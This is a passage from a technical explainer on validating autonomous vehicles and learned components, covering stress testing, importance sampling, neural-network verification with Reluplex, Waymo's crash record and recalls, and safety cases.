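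These figures assume that the tests of a scenario are no harder than ordinary drives of that type. In practice, testers try to choose harder ones, which helps if they have guessed correctly what is hard for the vehicle. Zhao and colleagues show that if a fault is spread evenly over all the scenarios, scenario-based testing is better than random driving only if its tests trigger the fault more often. The model also assumes that repairs work and introduce no new faults. That assumption is optimistic even for code, and more so for a network that engineers have to retrain.

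The number of faults found is a poor guide to which method made the vehicle safer. Removing 50 faults that each affect one drive in 100 million lowers the failure probability by one in 2 million, whereas removing a single fault that affects one drive in 100,000 lowers it twenty times as much.

### Full coverage and the remaining risk

Software researchers have long known that coverage doesn't measure residual risk, the probability of failure that remains after testing and repair. Zhao and colleagues cite Hamlet and Taylor's 1990 paper *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. Partition testing divides the possible inputs into groups and tests at least one from each, much as testers do when they cover a list of logical scenarios.

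If scenario $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of driving and the vehicle fails in a fraction $\theta_i$ of its drives, the overall probability of failure is

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

Full coverage means every scenario has been tested at least once. It does not measure $w_i$, and one test gives very little information about $\theta_i$. Suppose the courier fails in 10 percent of drives in a scenario that makes up half its work, and handles the other 99 scenarios perfectly. It then fails on 5 percent of all drives. Testing each scenario once gives 100 percent coverage, but has a 90 percent chance of revealing no failure.

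To estimate the residual risk, testers have to run many random tests in each scenario, or correct for having chosen harder tests. They also need to know the shares $w_i$. Zhao and colleagues consider estimating these an open problem for driverless cars, partly because new roads and roadworks keep changing them.

Testers don't need the shares if they show that every $\theta_i$ is low enough, but this takes far more tests. By the zero-failure rule, about 3,000 random drives without a failure are enough to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the overall failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. To claim the same for all 100 scenarios, testers need about 3,000 failure-free tests of each, or 300,000 in total. That is enough because, if any scenario were above the limit, it would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing all its tests. The limit then still holds if the courier moves to a city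 with a different mix of scenarios, as long as the drives within each scenario stay the same.

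## Searching simulations for failures and proving their absence

Testers can run 300,000 tests in a simulator, where they also control everything outside the robot, such as when a child sets off and how slippery the grass is. They can therefore have a program search for a combination of these conditions that makes the robot fail. For some networks, they can also try to prove that no input in a stated range gives a wrong output.

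### The likeliest accident

A simulator normally draws its disturbances, such as wind, sensor errors and other people's movements, at random from a probability model. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, have a learning program pick them instead, one time step after another. Each run earns the program a score:

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \;+\; \begin{cases} R & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

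Here $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ when the simulation is in state $s_t$, $R$ is a fixed reward, and $d$ is the distance by which the run missed a failure. Before the program has found any failure, $d$ guides its search. A run in which the courier stops 20 centimetres from a child scores better than one in which it stops 5 metres away. Once the program has found a failure, the first term steers it towards more probable failures.

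Without the log-probability term, the search would return many accidents of little interest, since an oncoming driver can always swerve into the robot at the last moment. Suppose one collision needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs a single disturbance with a probability of one in a million. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −6.9 for the first collision and −13.8 for the second, so the program ranks the first collision higher.

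Lee and colleagues tried this on a prototype of ACAS Xa, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only the compiled software and couldn't read its internal state, so their search program controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and replayed them to return to any earlier moment. The program used Monte Carlo tree search, which uses most runs to try opening sequences of seeds that have scored well but occasionally tries others.

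In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a path to a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between the first instruction and the pilot's response, so the pilot who had been told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search succeeded in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three pilots received an instruction to climb at the same rate, because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

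The estimated likelihood of such accidents depends on the probability model. Several of the near-collisions involved a pilot suddenly manoeuvring towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic alerts that make pilots more watchful.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later applied the method to road vehicles. In its tests, deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found more probable failures than tree search did, and did so more efficiently.

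The same search can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side, and rewarded the search program for runs in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. The search could help engineers who have retrained a network, because it looks directly for new mistakes, but it doesn't show which version fails more often. The counts aren't failure rates, because the search kept up to ten paths per starting position, chosen for their scores. For failure rates, Lee and colleagues cite large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17 to 54 percent.

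### When the search finds nothing

In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the program found no near-collision. Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether none was possible or the search missed one. They also gave ordinary random simulation the same computing time as the tree search on 100 encounters. The tree search found more near-collisions as its time increased, but random simulation found none, so anyone who had seen only the random runs might have thought the encounters harmless.

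When a random sample of runs contains no failures, testers can use the zero-failure rule to put an upper bound on the failure rate. They can't do this when a search finds no failures, because the program chooses each run based on earlier ones, and nobody knows how likely it was to find a failure if one existed. Testers can get a rough idea of that likelihood by planting faults in the robot and counting how many the search finds. As with mutation testing, though, the result applies only to faults like the planted ones.

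A search that finds no failures would be much stronger evidence that none exist if passing a hard test implied passing all the easier ones. Testers could then try the hardest cases the robot should manage and infer the rest. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call an autopilot with this property "rational" and note that most test methods assume it. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested lacked this property or a related one, that an autopilot able to complete a manoeuvre from one position can also complete it from every position along the way.

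The courier robot might brake for a child 8 metres ahead but try to steer round a child at 12 metres, where it has more room. The second case is easier, yet the robot might fail it because it has switched to a manoeuvre it performs badly. The assumption that a robot which passes the harder case will also pass the easier one is a form of the uniformity hypothesis, and it fails because a small change in the situation can change the robot's plan.

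A search can also find failures that aren't the robot's fault. Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the vehicle can physically do, and so reject vehicles unfairly. If the courier travels at 12 km/h, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 2.9 metres to stop. If a child steps out 2 metres ahead and there is no room to steer, no software can prevent the collision. Tests can also be too easy. In another of their examples, a car reaches a green light at a speed that lets it pass without doing anything, so the test can't distinguish good driving from reckless driving.

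### Oversampling with a correction

Adaptive stress testing finds failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. Importance sampling can do that with far fewer runs than random testing. Testers make dangerous situations more common in the simulator than in the street, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator. After $n$ runs, the estimated probability of failure is

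$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i),$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the robot fails in run $i$ and 0 otherwise.

The courier meets a child with a sledge on one delivery in 20,000. Suppose it hits the child in 10 percent of these meetings and never fails otherwise, so its true failure probability is 5 in a million. A thousand random deliveries would almost certainly include no collisions. If testers instead stage such a meeting in half of the thousand runs, they expect 500 meetings and 50 collisions. They weight each collision by the real frequency of meetings divided by the staged frequency, which is $(1/20{,}000)/(1/2)$, or 1/10,000. The estimate is then $50 \times (1/10{,}000)/1{,}000$, which equals the true probability of 5 in a million. The typical error is about 14 percent, and random testing would need roughly ten million runs to match it.

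The saving in runs depends on guessing correctly which situations cause failures. Suppose the robot has a second fault that makes it fail on one ordinary delivery in 10,000. This fault causes twenty times as many failures as the sledge. Only about 500 of the thousand runs are ordinary deliveries, so the testers have a 95 percent chance of missing it. They would then report about 5 failures per million deliveries when the true figure is about 105. In the other 5 percent of cases, they would see a failure with a weight of 2 and report at least 2,000 per million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but almost any single estimate is badly wrong.

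Calculating the weights also requires the operational profile. If sledges are five times as common as the testers think, the estimated risk from them will be a fifth of the true risk, no matter how many runs the testers add.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied the idea to simulated traffic. They trained the surrounding cars to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move at selected moments. This greatly reduced the required test miles, which would otherwise run to hundreds of millions, and kept the estimate unbiased. By 2023, a method that trained the traffic only on safety-critical moments had made such evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The researchers tested it with a real automated car on a track, surrounded by simulated vehicles.

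*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws test cases from a very large study of everyday driving, choosing them both to resemble real driving and to include high-risk cases. This should make testers less likely to miss ordinary faults while looking for unusual ones, but the recordings only include situations that the drivers in the study encountered.

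### Seventeen near-misses on the road

All these methods assume that the robot behaves in the simulator as it would in the street. Simulation fidelity is the degree to which it does, and Zhao and colleagues propose a way to measure the part of it that matters for estimating risk. Let $\hat\theta^r$ be the failure probability estimated from road tests and $\hat\theta^s$ the one estimated from simulated tests. The simulator passes if

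$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\theta^s-\hat\theta^r|<\epsilon\bigr) > 1-\alpha,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable difference and $1-\alpha$ the required confidence.

They illustrate this with invented figures. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4 percent, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones, a rate of 2.25 percent. The assessors want 95 percent confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The observed difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of about 0.88. If we treat the uncertainty as a bell curve centred on the observed difference, with the standard error as its standard deviation, only 83 percent of it lies within the 2-point limit, so the simulator does not meet the assessors' requirement.

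Failing means the evidence isn't good enough to rely on the simulator. It doesn't show that the simulator is wrong, since chance could easily produce a difference of 1.15 points. In the example, the assessors next double the simulated runs to 4,000, see 102 near-misses and reach 91 percent. They then improve the simulator, see 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs and just exceed 95 percent.

The extra runs helped less than it seems. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25 percent, doubling the runs would have raised the confidence only from 83 to 84 percent, and unlimited runs would have raised it to about 85. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios, which simulation can't reduce. If engineers try to improve the simulator by repeatedly adjusting it until it agrees with the same 500 scenarios, they may be fitting it to chance features of a small sample.

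Near-misses are common enough for this comparison, but collisions may not be. Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, and the test may then certify a simulator that also underestimates failures. Suppose the courier has a collision in one road scenario in 10,000, always because it slides on snow, and the simulator gives snow the same grip as dry asphalt. Five hundred road scenarios have a 95 percent chance of including no collision. The simulator produces none either, so the two estimates agree. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the bell curve is a poor approximation with so few failures.

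Even when plenty of data shows that a robot fails equally often in the simulator and on the street, it may fail in different ways. It might slide on snow on the street but misjudge bicycles in the simulator, and engineers who used the simulator to find faults would then fix the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues want assessors to combine their measure with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully engineers developed them, but they leave the mathematics of that combination to future work. For the courier robot, someone would have to measure how its wheels grip snow and compare the result with the simulator's figure.

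### Every input in a range

In formal verification of a network, a program called a verifier takes the trained weights, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the range, rather than testing a sample of inputs.

A tiny network, adapted from an example in Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, shows how this can work. It has one input $x$ and two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's total is $x$, the second's is $-x$, and the network adds their outputs. We want to prove that the result never exceeds 1 if $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Each neuron is either on, with a positive total, or off, so there are four cases:

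| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | above 0, up to 1 | $x$ |
| off | on | from −1, below 0 | $-x$ |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 |
| on | on | none | – |

In each case the result is a linear function of the input, so its largest value is easy to find, and it is never more than 1. These four short calculations establish that limit for infinitely many inputs without the uniformity hypothesis, which a test plan would have needed to generalize from a few tested values to the rest.

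Larger networks work the same way. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that networks consist of linear equations apart from their activation functions, and standard methods handle linear equations easily. The difficulty is again the number of on-off cases, which can be up to $2^{300}$ for a network with 300 ReLU neurons.

Reluplex, the verifier built by Katz and colleagues, puts off splitting into cases for as long as it can. It searches for a counterexample, an input in the range that breaks the condition, as follows:

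1. It treats each neuron's total and output as separate unknowns and solves the linear equations, ignoring for the moment that ReLU ties the two together.
2. If some neuron's output doesn't match its total, it changes one of them and repairs the equations that this upsets.
3. If the same neuron has needed five such corrections, it splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and another with it off.

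The verifier also keeps narrowing the range of values each neuron can take. If a neuron's total is $2x + 1$ and $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the total is at least 1, so the neuron is always on and needs no split. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others. If at least one case satisfies both the equations and the ReLU rule, the verifier has found a counterexample. If every case leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists.

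Katz and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on the worst networks. Proof time also depends on the size of the range. For one input, they proved in six seconds that changes of up to 0.01 in the network's inputs would not alter its answer. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took about four hours.

### Forty-five small networks

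Their main test case was ACAS Xu, a relative of ACAS Xa for unmanned aircraft that advises turns rather than climbs. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used.

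Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and approaching fast. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in under eight hours of computing. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property covering a very wide range of inputs, that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

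The verifier also found counterexamples, including an input for which a network disagreed with the original table. Engineers had already seen this fault in simulations and planned to remove it by retraining. Retraining invalidates the proofs, just as it invalidates a test record, but engineers can rerun the verifier on the new weights in hours or days rather than collect another long run of deliveries.

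Another property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow aircraft. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The engineers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The mistake was therefore in the property, and a proof that the networks satisfied it would not have revealed that. A smaller problem with the proofs is that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors, but they concede that this does not strictly guarantee the results.

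None of the ten properties covers whether the aircraft will miss each other. In the first property above, both aircraft fly at more than 950 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. The strongest turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof establishes that the network gives a warning in this situation, but a useful warning has to come much earlier.

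To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers have to analyse the closed loop. The network's advice changes the aircraft's path, which changes the network's next inputs, and so on until the danger has passed. A verifier has to start from a range of positions, work out all the advice the network could give from them, and calculate every position the aircraft could reach before the network next gives advice. It also needs assumptions about how the other aircraft moves. Katz and colleagues suggest combining Reluplex with an earlier analysis of an ACAS X table that identified starting positions from which no collision could occur.

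### No formula for a pedestrian

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write down because each input is a physical quantity. "Directly ahead" is a range of angles, and "approaching fast" is a range of headings and speeds. The courier's camera, by contrast, produces a million pixels with three colour values each, and no list of ranges for those three million numbers identifies the pictures that contain a child.

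However fast the verifier is, somebody has to supply the property to prove. This is still true of *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the approach to convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images. To state that the network detects every pedestrian, engineers would need an exact rule for deciding which pictures show one. If they had such a rule, they could run it on the robot instead of the network.

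They can instead prove that the answer stays the same for all pictures very close to a given photograph, which rules out adversarial examples among those pictures. This guarantee is narrower than it may seem. Suppose the proof allows every pixel to change in brightness by up to 2 percent. Most pictures in that range are the original photograph with faint speckles. If a child in a dark coat takes one step across the snow, pixels at the edge of the coat change from nearly black to nearly white, so the new picture lies far outside the range, although any person would call it the same scene.

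Another option is to describe the scene with a few quantities, such as the child's position and the height of the sun, and have a graphics program turn them into pixels. A proof could then cover every picture the program draws within those ranges. Whether the proof applies to a real street would again depend on the simulation's fidelity, and also on whether the chosen quantities include what matters. Even much coarser descriptions are hard to make complete. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and know of no method that completely defines an operational design domain (ODD).

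Engineers can still use proofs on the parts of the courier robot that work with a few meaningful numbers. They might prove that the braking software always stops the robot in time if it receives the child's distance and speed to within 10 percent. If the camera network misclassifies the child as a snowdrift, the braking software never receives those numbers, so the proof doesn't apply.

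## What fleets of driverless cars have shown in service

Counting how often a car hits pedestrians does not require defining a pedestrian in pixels. A service record covers common and rare situations in the proportions in which they occur on real streets, and it reflects how a vehicle's coded and learned parts perform together. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has one of the best-documented records. According to that record, its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. But between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo also issued at least five recalls over particular situations that its cars handled badly.

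### The average record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Its researchers have also written a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo has summarised that paper, and eWeek covered it in *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a separate study that used insurance claims. The main outside analysis is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The IIHS compared Waymo's cars with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

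| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's website | 270 million | crashes with any injury | 82% |
| Waymo's website | 270 million | crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |
| Peer-reviewed paper | 56.7 million | suspected serious injuries | 85% |
| Peer-reviewed paper | 56.7 million | crashes that injured pedestrians | 92% |
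| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | bodily-injury claims | 92% |
| IIHS | about 50 million | crashes reportable to police | 68% |

The IIHS figure is the lowest, but it doesn't contradict the others, because it includes many minor crashes. An earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers, over 7.1 million miles, found a similar gap, with 80 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries but only 55 percent fewer crashes that police recorded.

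Some of these percentages are based on few crashes. Waymo's website reports 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected. Chance variation in a count of 185 would put the reduction between about 79 and 85 percent. For pedestrians, Waymo reports 87 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 93 percent. That implies only six or seven crashes, and a range of about 85 to 98 percent. Neither range includes uncertainty in the human crash rate, so the real uncertainty is larger.

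Deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison with human drivers. At the national rate RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 21 percent chance of one death or none over that distance.

### Comparing like with like

American companies have to report even very minor crashes of driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Records of human crashes come mostly from the police, who don't hear of many small ones. Researchers therefore have to decide which driverless crashes would have reached the police. The IIHS estimated that 21.6 percent would have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply written rules to the companies' descriptions, and classed 26.8 percent of comparable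 crashes as definitely or possibly reportable. If the higher share is right, the 68 percent reduction the IIHS found falls to about 60 percent.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new, while many human drivers have old ones. The insurance study tested this by comparing Waymo with human-driven recent models that have driver-assistance systems. Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than those cars, only slightly below the 92 percent reduction relative to human drivers overall.

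Empty cars matter more. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the crashes Jang used to compare injuries. The figure was 44 percent when the driverless car had passengers and 14 percent when it didn't. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others, the number of injury crashes would rise by just over half, and Waymo's 82 percent reduction would be about 72 percent. This is a rough correction, since trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed. The injuries avoided because nobody was in the car are a real benefit, but they aren't evidence of better driving.

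Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which probably makes its cars look worse. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could make them more likely to be hit from behind, though Jang saw no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

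All these comparisons apply to particular roads and a particular system. Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Comparing them with human drivers in the same cities is fairer, but doesn't show how they would perform on other roads. In Austin, the IIHS found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. This could be chance if the cars had driven few miles there. Waymo once left Atlanta out of its own charts because its cars had driven few miles in that city.

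One company's good safety record isn't evidence about another company's cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark, while Cruise's was well above it.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 17 October 2025, after media reports of a Waymo car that failed to do so, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo recalled its software that December.

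Waymo gave its explanation in a form it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

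Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It isn't clear from the form whether the prediction method was a learned component. In either case, testers could have checked the new predictions and the older features separately and found nothing wrong, because the fault arose from how they interacted at a stopped bus.

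The violations continued after the correction. The Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received 20 citations there by 1 December, the latest of them after the fix (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight of the 20 had another cause or one that Waymo hadn't identified.

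One later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

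In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

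Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so it left some of the problem in place, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the fix, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose the cars passed six buses a month before the fix, and the fix prevented three-quarters of these incidents. Nine months of school would still produce 13 or 14 incidents, compared with 12 before the fix.

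Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, a period of roughly 20 school weeks. It had received 12 in seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. If bus cameras and police were catching violations as reliably as before, this is good evidence that violations fell sharply. It is weaker evidence that the November 2025 correction worked, because Waymo made further changes afterwards. Some failures also led to no citation, including the first one that Waymo linked to the fault, on 22 September 2025.

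### A rare failure in a large average

Suppose a car meets some situation once in 100,000 miles and fails in it one time in ten. In 270 million miles, the fleet meets it 2,700 times and fails 270 times. If one failure in 100 injures somebody, the result is about three injury crashes. Adding these to the 185 injury crashes implied by Waymo's figures leaves the reduction compared with human drivers at 82 percent. Even if every failure injured somebody, the total would be 455, still 56 percent below the human figure.

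A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still regularly fail at something any competent driver would be expected to do. The average also depends on what counts as a failure. The school-bus violations in Waymo's recall report did not add to its crash rate because none of them led to a collision, so crash figures alone would not have shown the problem. NHTSA learned of it from the media, and Austin's school buses had cameras that filmed passing cars.

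The average also combines many versions of the software. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so the release with the school-bus fault covered roughly 16 million miles in its two months of wide use. At Waymo's average rate, about 11 injury crashes would be expected over that distance. A release with a 20 percent higher rate would have about 13, a difference that chance could easily produce. Minor collisions are more informative because there are more of them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles as enough to detect moderate to large differences in their frequency.

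### Driving into water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and kept going. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that a creek in San Antonio swept the car away that day, and that crews had pulled another Waymo car from high water in the city on 4 April. Waymo paused its service there and recalled 3,791 vehicles.

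The car might well have passed a test of whether it could recognise floodwater, because the mistake was in what it did after recognising the water. Waymo first narrowed the cars' operational design domain, changing its maps and weather rules to keep them away from fast roads at places and times with a higher risk of flooding. Engineers can check such a restriction without knowing how the car will judge the depth of water, but it works only if somebody predicts where the floods will be. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

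Another recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Testers could easily include an officer directing traffic in their list of situations without thinking to block the car's view of the officer partway through.

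### What a repair shows

To address the school-bus fault, Waymo stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying put for the bus. If that is a coded rule, a reviewer can confirm which instruction takes precedence, and testers can repeat the old failures and check that the car still makes way for an ambulance. But even if the rule works perfectly, the car can still pass a bus, as happened in January, if it receives a wrong answer about the bus's signals.

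If engineers instead retrained a network that predicts other road users' movements, they would have to show that its predictions had improved for buses ahead and oncoming buses, on narrow and wide roads, at dusk and in rain. They would also have to check for new mistakes around other vehicles.

Road data can quickly show that a frequent failure has become less frequent, but showing that it has become rare takes much longer. Suppose again that a car meets a stopped school bus once in 100,000 miles. By the zero-failure rule, 29 encounters without a failure are enough to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the car now fails less than one time in ten. The fleet would need about 3 million miles for that, which it drives in less than two weeks. To claim less than one failure in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 300 million miles, which is more than the whole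 record to June 2026.

Waymo's repair to its freeway driving software shows how a fix can seem to have worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which cars drove into construction zones. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zones or had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. It restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

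Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in at least eleven more incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury. Many of the incidents happened on the same days, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same roadworks, so their trips aren't independent trials. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways nationwide. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

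## Safety arguments that join the evidence

Waymo's engineers could have got good results from testing the cars' predictions, reviewing the rule about school buses and counting crashes, even though a car still drove past a stopped bus. Whoever approves a vehicle has to judge what such results show together and what they leave uncertain. Engineers in several industries set out this judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose rules require a safety case.

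### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "the courier robot is acceptably safe on the streets of Oslo". Engineers keep dividing it into narrower claims until they reach ones that a test result, proof or measurement can support directly. They often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the reasoning that connects them.

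One branch might claim that the robot stops in time when somebody steps in front of it. The engineers divide this into three claims: the camera network detects the person within half a second, the braking software reacts within a tenth of a second, and the brakes then stop the robot within 2 metres. A test score supports the claim about the network, requirements-based tests with MC/DC support the claim about the software, and track measurements support the claim about the brakes.

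The step from these three claims to the branch's own claim also needs support. Suppose the network detects each person within half a second of receiving the picture, but the camera delivers its pictures 0.3 seconds late. All three claims are true, yet at 12 km/h the robot stops a metre further on than the engineers calculated. Repeating the three sets of tests wouldn't reveal this, because the mistake is in the reasoning that joins the claims.

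The argument also holds only in its stated context, which is why Paterson and colleagues distinguish a network's safety from its performance. In one of their examples, a network correctly reads a sign meant for traffic leaving a motorway but misjudges where the sign is. If the car responds to the sign by stopping abruptly on the main carriageway, it could cause an accident.

### Five claims about a learned component

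Much of the safety argument for coded behaviour relies on traceability. Learned components lack this traceability, so engineers have to argue from the environment and the data. That argument depends mostly on five claims.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the domain includes everything that matters | Accident records, expert review, logs from real use | A cause of failure that nobody listed, such as snow |
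| The training and test data represent the domain | Coverage measures, comparison with the operational profile, checks of the labels | A missing combination, wrong labels, test pictures that nearly copy training pictures |
| Behaviour in tested cases carries over to the cases between them | Failure rates for each group, robustness proofs, searches for failures | A group that mixes easy and hard cases, such as ice and snow |
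| The system stays inside its domain or detects that it has left | Tests of how it recognises the boundary | A change that its sensors can't measure or notice too late |
| The tested version is the one in use | A match between the tested file and the installed file | Retraining, or compression of the network after the tests |

A description of the domain can give too little detail about the things it lists, as well as leaving things out. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an office robot whose makers listed walls and doors but not their materials. Some laser scanners can't detect translucent material, so the robot could drive into a glass door even though its makers had listed doors.

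The claim about cases between the tested ones is the uniformity hypothesis, in whichever form the engineers can defend. It is usually the weakest of the five claims because it concerns what the network has learned, whereas the others concern things that people can at least inspect, such as a list, a data set or a file.

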